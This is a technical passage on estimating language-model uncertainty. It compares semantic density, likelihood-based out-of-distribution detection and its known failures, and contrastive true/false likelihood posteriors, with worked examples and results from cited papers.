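Exact likelihoods reduce the number of samples the method needs. An ordinary kernel density estimate would need many repeated samples to show that "Protamine" is more common than "Give protamine". The language model can compute both probabilities directly, so the method needs each string only once. Qiu and Miikkulainen therefore use diverse beam search, a decoding method that looks for likely answers that differ from one another. They also normalize the likelihoods by length and apply a temperature of 0.1, which gives far more weight to the most likely tokens. At that temperature, the odds between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 58 to 1.

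This example leaves out those two adjustments and uses the four heparin strings as the references. If the smaller model classifies protamine and vitamin K as contradictory, "Protamine" has a semantic density of 0.28 + 0.25 + 0.17 = 0.70 and "Vitamin K" has 0.30, which are the probabilities of the two meanings. If it classifies them as unrelated, the densities become 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.85 and 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65. The ranking is the same, but the two numbers now add up to 1.5, so they can't be the probabilities of the two meanings. Semantic density isn't a probability density either, because Qiu and Miikkulainen drop the constant that would make the kernel integrate to 1.

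They tested it on seven models, from Mistral 7B to Mixtral 8x22B, with ten reference answers per question. The table averages their AUROCs over the models. "Agreement" is an earlier score that measures how strongly an answer agrees with the other sampled answers, without using likelihoods.

| Dataset | Semantic density | Agreement | Length-normalized likelihood | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
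| CoQA | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| SciQ | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Semantic density beat all six scores it was compared with in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Part of its lead over semantic entropy comes from the test's design, which counted every distinct answer among the ten as a separate case, even though semantic entropy can't rank answers to the same question. In the test by Phillips and colleagues, which had one answer per question, semantic entropy reached 0.80 on TriviaQA.

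Agreement is a fairer comparison because it also scores each answer separately. On average, semantic density scores 0.04 to 0.05 higher than agreement on three datasets and about the same on Natural Questions. The exact likelihoods can have contributed roughly that much at most here, unless the differences in how the two methods measure similarity put semantic density at a disadvantage. Qiu and Miikkulainen found that the model's likelihoods were badly calibrated in the two cases where agreement scored higher. In one of these, Llama 3 8B on CoQA, agreement scored 0.795 and semantic density 0.738.

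The grading was also crude, because an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with a reference exceeded 0.3. Semantic density still performed best overall when Qiu and Miikkulainen varied this threshold from 0.1 to 1, and its AUROC generally rose as the grading became stricter. It performed much worse on one-sentence summaries of news documents, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.68.

The gap between semantic density's 0.84 on TriviaQA and the roughly 0.6 for the predicted mixture's likelihood is only limited evidence that the single-pass approximation is the problem, because the two experiments used different models, grades and measures of similarity. Scoring up to ten answers per question also makes the task easier, since some of the later beams will be odd answers that disagree with all the others. Qiu and Miikkulainen partly address this by computing the AUROC separately for each beam,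 and semantic density did consistently well even on the first beam, which is decoded greedily. Fresh samples therefore probably help, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of replacing embeddings with judgments about meaning.

With ten sampled references, each question needs ten generations from the language model, and each scored answer needs up to 20 comparisons by the smaller model, because the program compares each pair in both directions. Four references gave nearly the same AUROC as ten in most cases. The predicted mixture needs 128,000 sampled answers up front for each language model and dataset, but none afterward. Neither density can detect a mistake that the language model repeats every time, and semantic entropy has the same limitation.

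### Neither score is a tested probability

Both papers report how well their scores rank answers, but neither tests calibration, even in its appendices. The fidelity check by Phillips and colleagues doesn't test it because it is a rank correlation with the spread of the samples. The entropies and log-densities can be any positive or negative number, so they can't serve as probabilities without further work. The 2026 paper *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* makes the same point about most of the scores it tests on models that also read images. It could measure the calibration of those scores only after using labeled answers to fit a map from scores to error rates.

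Semantic density is easier to mistake for a confidence because it always lies between 0 and 1. Qiu and Miikkulainen say this range makes it convenient to set a fixed threshold. But an answer unrelated to every reference answer has a semantic density of 0.5, and the method does not ensure that such answers are right half the time.

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) measures the ECE of a system's confidence in the one meaning it selects as its answer, a test that would suit both methods. Semantic density could be evaluated this way without modification, but it would probably do badly wherever unrelated answers get half credit.

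The first step would be to compute a probability for each meaning from the predicted mixture. For "protamine", this requires integrating the density over all the embeddings with that meaning, but nobody knows the boundary of that region in 16 dimensions. A program could sample embeddings from the mixture and count how many fall inside the region, but it would still need a rule for deciding which ones mean "protamine". A second model couldn't decide by reading the answers, because the sampled embeddings come without text.

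## Checking whether low density signals unfamiliar input

A builder could fit a density to familiar inputs and use low values to detect questions unlike the past cases, such as questions about newborns when all the past cases were adults. Researchers call such inputs "out-of-distribution". But unfamiliar inputs sometimes have higher densities than familiar ones, even under a model that fits its data well, so the builder has to test whether low density identifies unfamiliar inputs before relying on it.

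### House numbers and bacteria

In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. They then computed likelihoods for photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN. The house numbers got higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs held out from training.

Here the AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input has a lower likelihood than a random familiar one. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured 0.095 on this pair of datasets with an autoregressive image model. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) measured 0.105 with a continuous flow. Both are far below 0.5, so the unfamiliar inputs usually had higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. Yet when Bomatter and colleagues trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC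 was 0.980, so someone who ran only that test would have concluded that low likelihood does signal unfamiliar input.

Ren and colleagues found a milder failure with DNA. A program that identifies bacteria in a patient's blood will encounter uncatalogued species, and it should flag them instead of assigning them to known ones. They trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The model's likelihood distinguished new classes from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, so a new bacterium with a suitable share could receive a higher likelihood than a known one.

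### Simple inputs get high likelihood

Suppose an image model has correctly learned how much neighboring pixels in photographs differ in brightness, but nothing about what photographs show. It treats each difference between neighbors as Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so a difference of d lowers the log-density by d²/200. In a typical photograph d² averages 100, so 1,000 differences lower the log-density by 500 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). If the differences in a house-number image have a standard deviation of 5, d² averages 25 and 1,000 differences lower the log-density by only 125 nats. The model therefore gives the house-number image a log-density 375 nats higher than the photograph's, and it gives an image of a single color one that is 500 nats higher.

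*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that real flows, which are more complicated, also learn local pixel correlations and transformations that aren't specific to the training images.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, tested how an image's simplicity affects its likelihood. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, detecting single-color images by their low likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.024, because these images almost always had higher likelihoods than real photographs. Random noise gave an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat color, the likelihood rose steadily. Across all their datasets, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation below −0.9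 with its compressed size. They concluded that compressed size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood does.

### The densest point is not a typical one

High-dimensional densities have another peculiarity, which appears even when the model is exactly right. The log-density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is

ln p(z) = −½(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₀₀²) − 500 ln 2π

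At the center every coordinate is zero, so the first term is zero. In a random sample each squared coordinate averages 1, so the sum is about 1,000 and the log-density is about 500 nats lower, which makes the center about e⁵⁰⁰ times as dense as a typical sample. But so little of the volume lies near the center that practically no sample lands there. Samples lie about √1,000, or 31.6, from the center, and this distance varies by only about 0.7 from one sample to the next. A detector that flags only low densities would therefore accept the center as the most familiar point.

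Sequences behave the same way. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but its probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A typical sequence has about ten tails.

Nalisnick and colleagues responded in 2019 with a typicality test, which flags an input if its log-likelihood is far below or far above the average for familiar data. In the experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, the test raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790 but lowered it for celebrity portraits from 0.496 to 0.421. The portraits looked typical because their likelihoods fell within the broad range for CIFAR-10. The test most strongly flagged CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, even though they were familiar.

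The test also misses some unfamiliar inputs in the Gaussian example. A point whose first coordinate is 31.6 and whose other 999 coordinates are zero has an almost exactly typical log-density, although no sample would ever look like it.

Researchers disagree about how much of the failure on images comes from typicality. Lily Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that errors in the fitted models cause the failure, in which case better models would solve the problem.

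### Density depends on coordinates

Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere and no value is more familiar than another. If we record y = x² instead, the change-of-variables formula gives y a density of 1/(2x), which is 50 at x = 0.01 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. If we record the square root of x, the density is 2√x, and the same two points have densities of 0.2 and 1.90, which reverses their order. The data haven't changed, since we can recover x from either record.

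A linear transformation, such as standardizing each entry of a hidden state, multiplies every density by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. Nonlinear transformations can change the ranking, and a language model applies many of them between one layer and the next.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, built a general argument on this fact. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input is an anomaly shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent ways it is recorded. A classifier satisfies this principle, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any reversible change of file format. They show in three steps that density-based detection violates it.

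An invertible map can turn any continuous distribution with positive density into a uniform one by replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones. The density is then 1 everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can single out any input.

Second, an invertible map can give every input whatever density one likes. Let p be the true density and s any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate unchanged except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

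∫ p/s dt, taken from 0 to x_D

The map stretches space around each input by a factor of p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. In the example above, p = 1 and s = 1/(2x), so the factor is 2x, and integrating 2t from 0 to x gives the square, x².

Third, fixing the final distribution in advance doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, for any familiar point and any outlier, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities without changing the overall distribution. In the uniform coordinates of the first step, the map rotates a small region around the midpoint of the two points. The rotation is half a turn at the points' distance from the midpoint, which swaps them, and it decreases toward the edge of the region. Two flows could therefore both turn the same data into a perfect Gaussian, while one puts a given input near the center and the other puts it in the tail.

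These maps are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely tamper with inputs to mislead a detector. The argument shows that no guarantee can hold for every representation, but a density can still work well in a particular one. The argument applies to text only by analogy, because the probability of a string has no volume factor to manipulate. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of tokens or categories is also arbitrary and changes the probabilities.

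Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that ranking inputs by low density is optimal if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best ranking uses the ratio of the unfamiliar inputs' density to the familiar inputs' density, and a uniform spread makes the numerator constant. Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to guessing where unfamiliar inputs will fall. If they are uniform in x², x = 0.9 is more suspicious than x = 0.01, and if they are uniform in √x, the reverse is true.

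### Densities over learned representations

A trained network computes similar vectors for images with similar content, so a density over those vectors may be better at detecting unfamiliar input. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a diffusion model run as a differential equation, using a numerical solver and a random trace estimate. The familiar data was ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The table gives the average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets for detection without labels. The nearest-neighbor score is an image's distance to nearby familiar images.

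| Image encoder | Density | Nearest neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, trained with labels | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO, trained without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| ResNet50d, trained with labels | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE, trained without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |

Likelihood can detect unfamiliar input, but the encoder matters more than the choice of score. With MAE, the density scored 0.414 on photographs of plants and animals, so it again tended to be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. With ViT, a density that also used labels scored 0.964, while a Mahalanobis distance, which is far simpler to compute, scored 0.960.

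The encoder also has to suit the subject. On microscope images of tissue, the density detected tumors, the unfamiliar class, with an AUROC of 0.894 using an encoder trained on such images and 0.613 using DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

Järve and colleagues fitted a similar density to the vectors of a smaller network, ResNet-18. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with about 0.1 for likelihoods computed from pixels. Its average AUROC was 0.873 for datasets similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.917 for more distant ones. With 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, these averages fell to 0.522 and 0.638, while a single Gaussian without correlations reached 0.709 and 0.772. Järve and colleagues suggest that their network was too small or badly tuned for so many classes. This is plausible because the flexible density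 beat the Gaussian everywhere else.

### Dividing by a second likelihood

If smoothness or letter frequencies dominate a likelihood, the builder can divide by the likelihood from a second model that captures only those shared features. Ren and colleagues assume that an input has a background part and a meaningful part, and that the two are independent:

p(x) = p × p(meaningful part)

When both models assign the background the same likelihood, that likelihood cancels in the ratio. The second model trains on the same data with a random 10% to 20% of the pixels or letters replaced, which destroys most of the structure but keeps the overall statistics. In the earlier example, both models would have learned smoothness, so the house number's advantage of 375 nats would cancel.

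The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931 for house numbers and from 0.626 to 0.755 for bacteria. The bacteria result was the best of all the methods tested, but the ratio still ranked a familiar and an unfamiliar input in the wrong order about one time in four. Ren and colleagues also tuned the background model on other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, and a builder may not have comparable data.

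A ratio of densities also removes the dependence on coordinates. Recording x² instead of x multiplies both densities by 1/(2x), which cancels in the ratio. Le Lan and Dinh therefore regard ratios as more promising than single densities, though the builder still has to guess what unfamiliar inputs look like. The relative Mahalanobis distance for hidden states relies on the same idea.

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the second model. A compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of 2^(−L), so their score is

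S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where higher means less familiar. Suppose a plain image takes 2 bits per color value under the trained model and 1 under the compressor, while a familiar photograph takes 3.5 and 5.5. The likelihood favors the plain image, but S is 1 for the plain image and −2 for the photograph, which is the right order. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this score raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

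The correction doesn't help with every training dataset and can make detection worse. When Bomatter and colleagues applied it to a flow trained on celebrity portraits, the AUROC fell from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 on house numbers.

### Testing the noise behind an input

The inverse of a flow turns familiar inputs into Gaussian noise, so a builder can also apply it to an input and check whether the result looks like noise. Bomatter and colleagues do this for single images. The inverse flow turns the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image into 3,072 numbers that should behave like independent draws from a standard Gaussian.

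Their method, SITN, combines two tests. The Anderson–Darling test sorts the numbers and compares their distribution with the Gaussian curve. It would reject the point with one coordinate at 31.6 and the rest at zero, which a typicality test accepts. The other test checks for patterns in the order of the numbers. For example, 3,072 Gaussian draws sorted from smallest to largest would pass the Anderson–Darling test, but neighboring numbers would be nearly equal, and a Fourier transform would show this as an uneven power spectrum. SITN finds each test result's position among the results for held-out familiar images and reports the more extreme of the two positions.

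SITN had an AUROC of 0.946 on house numbers and 0.671 on portraits, compared with 0.790 and 0.421 for typicality. When portraits were the familiar data, SITN's AUROC was 0.910 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on house numbers. SITN still wrongly flags some familiar photographs with large plain areas because the flow fails to turn those areas into proper noise.

Passing such a test is weak evidence that an input is familiar. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) reports that flows turned even random-noise images into numbers that passed a test for normality. This is possible because a flow can map an unfamiliar input to an ordinary noise point, as the third step of Le Lan and Dinh's argument shows.

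### What a p-value means here

Tests of this kind can give a p-value, the chance that a familiar input would get a result at least as extreme as the new input's. The simplest way to compute it is to score held-out familiar inputs. If 9 of 999 score at least as extremely as the new input, then p = (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. A system that flags every input with p ≤ 0.01 will wrongly flag about 1% of familiar inputs, as long as future familiar inputs resemble the held-out ones. With SITN, the builder has to compute the p-value from the combined score, because if the two tests were independent, about 2% of familiar images would fall in the top 1% on at least one of them.

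An input with a p-value of 0.01 can have much less than a 99% chance of being unfamiliar. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are unfamiliar and the detector, which flags p-values of 0.01 or less, catches 60 of them. It also flags about 99 of the 9,900 familiar questions, so only 60 of the 159 flagged questions, or 38%, are unfamiliar. The p-value also isn't the probability that the answer is wrong, since the model can answer a familiar question incorrectly or an unfamiliar one correctly.

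The p-value's reference distribution also matters. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (2021) distinguishes between testing whether an input could have come from the fitted model and testing whether it could have come from the real data. A p-value computed directly from the Gaussian formula applies to the first test, so many familiar inputs will fail if the flow fits badly. Comparing with held-out familiar inputs restores the correct false-alarm rate, but Bomatter and colleagues expect a poor flow to miss more unfamiliar inputs.

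*Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing* (Kurscheidt and Vergari, ICML 2026) uses p-values to check the flow itself. On held-out familiar data, the p-values should be uniform, with 5% below 0.05, 10% below 0.10 and so on. According to the abstract, recalibrated p-values are useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs when the flow fits well enough.

### Likelihood and familiarity in text

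For text, the most obvious distortion comes from length. The table gives invented numbers for three texts that a hospital might score with a model fine-tuned on drug reports. The last column is the base model's log-likelihood minus the fine-tuned model's, so a higher number means the text is less familiar.

| Text | Tokens | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned model | Perplexity | Log-likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
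| Drug report (familiar) | 300 | −900 | 20 | −150 |
| Film review (unfamiliar) | 20 | −80 | 55 | +2 |
| Legal boilerplate (unfamiliar) | 100 | −100 | 2.7 | +20 |

Raw likelihood makes the drug report look the least familiar because it is the longest. Perplexity removes the effect of length and ranks the film review correctly, but it makes the boilerplate look the most familiar because formulaic text is easy to predict. The ratio ranks all three correctly because fine-tuning made the drug report much easier to predict and didn't help with the other two.

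Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested this ratio on Llama 2 and Mistral models in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024). With posts from 20 internet newsgroups as the familiar data and short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as the unfamiliar data, the raw likelihood of Llama 2 7B scored an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio scored 1.000. The raw likelihood did so badly because the newsgroup posts are much longer, and longer text generally has a lower likelihood. The main comparison is with raw likelihood, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from using perplexity alone, which adjusts for length.

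Distinguishing newsgroup posts from film reviews is easy, though. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection of text from other domains using distances between a pretrained language model's embeddings, without fine-tuning or likelihoods. On the harder task of picking out unsupported requests from ordinary requests to a digital assistant, the ratio raised the AUROC for Llama 2 7B from 0.821 to 0.917. A method that used labels for the familiar requests reached 0.982.

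The ratio can also do worse than the raw likelihood. On spam text messages, it lowered the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.866. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deliberate misspellings make spam unlike ordinary language, so the base model is a poor guide to it.

Short questions are harder still, and they matter most to a question-answering system. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect questions from outside a model's field, using one model fine-tuned on mathematics and another on law. They computed the ratio for the question, for the model's answer, and for the answer given the question.

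| Familiar field | Unfamiliar questions | Question | Answer alone | Answer given question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.751 |
| Mathematics | Everyday physics (PIQA) | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.988 |
| Law | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.387 | 0.888 | 0.131 |
| Law | Everyday physics (PIQA) | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.005 |

The answer alone is the safest choice because only it stays above 0.5 in every row. The ratio for the answer given the question is best for mathematics but almost completely backwards for law. A builder who validated the ratio on mathematics and then deployed it on law would mostly flag familiar questions.

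### Probes to run before trusting a density

The builder needs held-out familiar inputs and several sets of deliberately unfamiliar ones, some close to the familiar inputs and some distant from them. If a hospital's past cases are all adults, questions about newborns would be a close set and questions about contracts a distant one.

| Probe | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Score each unfamiliar set, then refit with the familiar and unfamiliar sets exchanged | An AUROC near or below 0.5 in any pairing |
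| Score blank, repetitive and formulaic inputs | They look more familiar than held-out inputs |
| Simplify an unfamiliar input step by step | Its density keeps rising |
| Rank inputs by length or compressed size alone | The ranking nearly matches the density's |
| Compute the density at the mean of the familiar data | It lies far above the range for real inputs, so a one-sided threshold would accept an input unlike any of them |
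| Refit the density at another layer or after a nonlinear transformation | The order of the inputs changes substantially |
| Compare a flow with a single Gaussian and with nearest-neighbor distances | The flow does no better |
| Compare the densities of training inputs and held-out familiar inputs | The held-out densities are clearly lower, which suggests overfitting |
| Compare a likelihood ratio with the raw likelihood on short, misspelled and oddly formatted text | The ratio has the lower AUROC |
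| Compute p-values for a fresh set of familiar inputs | Many more than 5% fall below 0.05 |
| Read the familiar inputs that look least familiar | They share a superficial feature, such as length or layout |
| Compare the density with grades for the model's answers | The AUROC is near 0.5, so the density can't rank answers by correctness even if it detects unfamiliar questions |

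## Estimating truth from two likelihoods of the same claim

Dividing one likelihood by another can remove the effect of features unrelated to familiarity, such as letter frequencies. The same operation can also help estimate whether a claim is true. A program scores the claim twice, once after a prompt that introduces it as true and once after a prompt that introduces it as false. The program then uses Bayes' rule to convert the two likelihoods into a probability that the claim is true, without any labeled answers.

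The method is a kind of generative classifier, which computes how likely a text is under each possible label and picks the label that makes the text most likely. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the approach developed from naive Bayes to modern language models, which need one pass per label. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses "true" and "false" as the labels and the ratio of the two likelihoods as a confidence score.

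### From Bayes' rule to a confidence

Let y be a claim. Bayes' rule gives

P(true given y) = p(y given true) × P(true) / [p(y given true) × P(true) + p(y given false) × P(false)]

P(true) is the prior, the share of true claims among those the system will score. Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

P(true given y) = 1 / (1 + [p(y given false) × P(false)] / [p(y given true) × P(true)])

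The fraction after the plus sign is the odds that the claim is false. Its inverse is the odds that the claim is true, and the logarithm of those odds is

s = ln p(y given true) − ln p(y given false) + ln(P(true) / P(false))

The fraction therefore equals e^−s, and

P(true given y) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

This last function, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Srey and colleagues call the difference between the two log-likelihoods contrastive factual evidence, and they call the final probability the contrastive factual posterior.

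The derivation is exact, but nobody knows the real distributions of true and false claims. Srey and colleagues replace them with a language model's likelihoods of the claim after the prompt "The following statement is factually true:" and after the same prompt with "false" instead of "true". Both likelihoods are exact for the model, so any error comes from using them in place of the real distributions.

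Suppose a claim about heparin has log-likelihoods of −41.0 after the "true" prompt and −42.2 after the "false" one. The evidence is the difference, 1.2, so the claim is e^1.2, or 3.3, times as likely after the "true" prompt. If half of all claims are true, the prior log-odds are zero and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2) = 0.77. If only 20% are true, the prior log-odds are −1.39 and the confidence falls to 0.45.

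### Dividing the evidence by length

By default, Srey and colleagues divide the evidence by the number of tokens, because differences between summed log-likelihoods can grow with the length of the claim. In the example, the evidence becomes 1.2 / 12 = 0.1, which lowers the confidence from 0.77 to 0.52.

Bayes' rule has no such division. If the model's two likelihoods matched the real distributions, the correct confidence would be 0.77, not 0.52. With the division, a 12-token claim reaches a confidence of 0.9 only if it is 9¹², or about 280 billion, times as likely after the "true" prompt as after the other one. Srey and colleagues acknowledge that their normalized scores only approximate the posterior.

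They also tested the evidence without the division, but converted it to a confidence by linear rescaling. They don't report the sigmoid of the undivided evidence, which is the confidence Bayes' rule gives.

### Errors that cancel

Suppose a claim contains a rare drug name, and the model gives it a log-likelihood that is 8 too low after each prompt. The correct values would be −33.0 and −34.2, but the difference is still 1.2 because the error cancels. Srey and colleagues base their error analysis on this cancellation.

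Let ε₁ be the model's log-likelihood after the "true" prompt minus the real log-likelihood among true claims. Let ε₀ be the same error for false claims, and δ the error in the prior log-odds. The total error in s is ε₁ − ε₀ + δ. A bound on the calibration error follows in three steps:

1. Calibration error here is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. It can't exceed the root-mean-square distance between the confidence and the true posterior, because errors on claims with the same confidence can only cancel when averaged.
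2. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than ¼, so an error in s changes the confidence by at most a quarter of that error.
3. The mean square of the error in s is its squared mean plus its variance. The variance of ε₁ − ε₀ is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance.

If μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the two errors, σ₁ and σ₀ their standard deviations, and κ their covariance, then

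calibration error ≤ ¼ √((μ₁ − μ₀ + δ)² + σ₁² + σ₀² − 2κ)

If the errors also have equal means and equal standard deviations σ, and the prior is correct, this simplifies to

calibration error ≤ σ√(1 − ρ) / (2√2)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. With σ = 2, the bound is 0.71 for uncorrelated errors, 0.22 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.07 for 0.99. Errors in the log-likelihood of a whole sentence could easily be larger. With σ = 10, even a correlation of 0.99 gives a bound of only 0.35.

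A high correlation is plausible because the same model scores the same words both times, but measuring it would require the real distributions. Srey and colleagues leave it as an empirical question. Cancellation can't correct a false belief. If a model has learned that vitamin K reverses heparin, it will assign that claim too high a likelihood after the "true" prompt relative to the "false" one, and the error will remain in the difference.

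Their ablation does show that the contrast is useful. The difference between the two likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.631 for the likelihood after the "true" prompt alone and 0.603 for the likelihood after the "false" prompt alone.

### The test in eight languages

The test used 48,680 short statements, 6,085 in each of eight languages, about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Azaria and Mitchell published the English originals in 2023. For *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), Xiao, Chan and colleagues translated them with GPT-4o and had linguists check the translations. Srey and colleagues list Hindi among the languages, but Xiao, Chan and colleagues list Indonesian in its place, so it is unclear where the Hindi statements came from.

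Srey and colleagues scored the statements with 12 base models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the post-trained version of each. They averaged the evidence over five pairs of prompts, assumed even prior odds, and compared the posterior with nine other scores. The table gives the averages for the posterior and four of those scores, and adds a constant answer of 0.5.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
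| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive posterior | 0.115 | 0.2405 | 0.689 |
| Sequence probability | 0.129 | 0.2641 | 0.567 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.144 | 0.2687 | 0.564 |
| Normalized true-or-false question | 0.206 | 0.2688 | 0.694 |
| P(True) | 0.339 | 0.3790 | 0.591 |
| Always 0.5 | About 0 | 0.2500 | 0.500 |

The normalized true-or-false question is P(True) with the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

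The ECE in the last row depends on the class balance. Srey and colleagues describe the classes as balanced, so about half the statements are true. Always answering 0.5 would therefore give an ECE close to zero, lower than that of any of the ten scores, and a Brier score of exactly 0.25.

The contrastive posterior is the only one of the ten scores with an average Brier score below 0.25, but the improvement is less than 4%. Its AUROC of 0.69 should allow a larger one. If the evidence for true and false claims followed two bell curves of equal width, a perfectly calibrated confidence with that AUROC would have a Brier score of about 0.22. The posterior probably misses much of this improvement because it stays too close to 0.5.

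The near tie in AUROC with the true-or-false question also hides large differences between settings. The averages combine these three:

| Setting | AUROC, posterior | AUROC, question | Brier, posterior | Brier, question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, plain text | 0.736 | 0.782 | 0.2405 | 0.2399 |
| Post-trained model, plain text | 0.678 | 0.751 | 0.2402 | 0.2462 |
| Post-trained model, chat format | 0.652 | 0.550 | 0.2409 | 0.3202 |

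In plain text, asking the question ranks claims better than the posterior does, but in chat format it barely beats guessing. The posterior is more stable across the two formats, which matters to builders who can only use a model through chat. Builders who can send plain text to a base model would do better to ask the question, at least for ranking.

### Low calibration error where discrimination is weak

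The posterior's lead in ECE comes entirely from Hindi and Thai. In the other six languages, sequence probability had the lower ECE.

| Language | AUROC, posterior | Brier score, posterior | ECE, posterior | ECE, sequence probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.778 | 0.231 | 0.158 | 0.123 |
| Spanish | 0.731 | 0.238 | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| French | 0.714 | 0.240 | 0.131 | 0.112 |
| German | 0.708 | 0.240 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
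| Italian | 0.701 | 0.241 | 0.123 | 0.115 |
| Portuguese | 0.697 | 0.241 | 0.123 | 0.117 |
| Thai | 0.601 | 0.246 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Hindi | 0.581 | 0.248 | 0.060 | 0.171 |

The posterior's ECE is highest in English, where it ranks claims best, and lowest in Hindi, where it ranks them worst. Confidences squeezed toward 0.5 would produce this pattern. Suppose a system assigns a confidence of 0.52 to half its claims and 0.48 to the other half. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are true, the AUROC is 0.70 and the ECE is 0.18. If a second system assigns the same confidences but the shares are 55% and 45%, its AUROC is 0.55 and its ECE is 0.03. The second system has the lower ECE because the share of true claims in each of its groups is close to 50%, and so are its confidences.

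The low ECE in Hindi and Thai is therefore of little use. Users can correctly tell from the confidences that they shouldn't rely on the claims, but the confidences barely help them decide which claims to check. Srey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and attribute part of the low ECE to compressed confidences. All the methods were weak in these two languages, although the true-or-false question did better, with AUROCs of 0.640 in Hindi and 0.628 in Thai.

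To transfer the stronger evidence from English, they also fine-tuned Qwen3.5 4B to move its evidence for each Hindi claim toward its evidence for the English translation. This required translations but no truth labels. On held-out Hindi claims, the AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English. Training the model to match both likelihoods separately, instead of only their difference, gave an AUROC of 0.571. On German claims, the AUROC rose less, from 0.850 to 0.874. These tests measured only AUROC, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned model's confidences were calibrated.

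### The prior has to come from somewhere

Prior odds of one to one were correct for this dataset because about half its statements are true. A deployed system might be right 90% of the time on one subject and 40% on another. Estimating those accuracy rates usually requires checking some answers, so a developer without labeled answers has to guess the prior.

Srey and colleagues simulated wrong priors by varying the share of false claims from 10% to 90% while still assuming even odds. The ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes, where always answering 0.5 would also give an ECE of 0.4.

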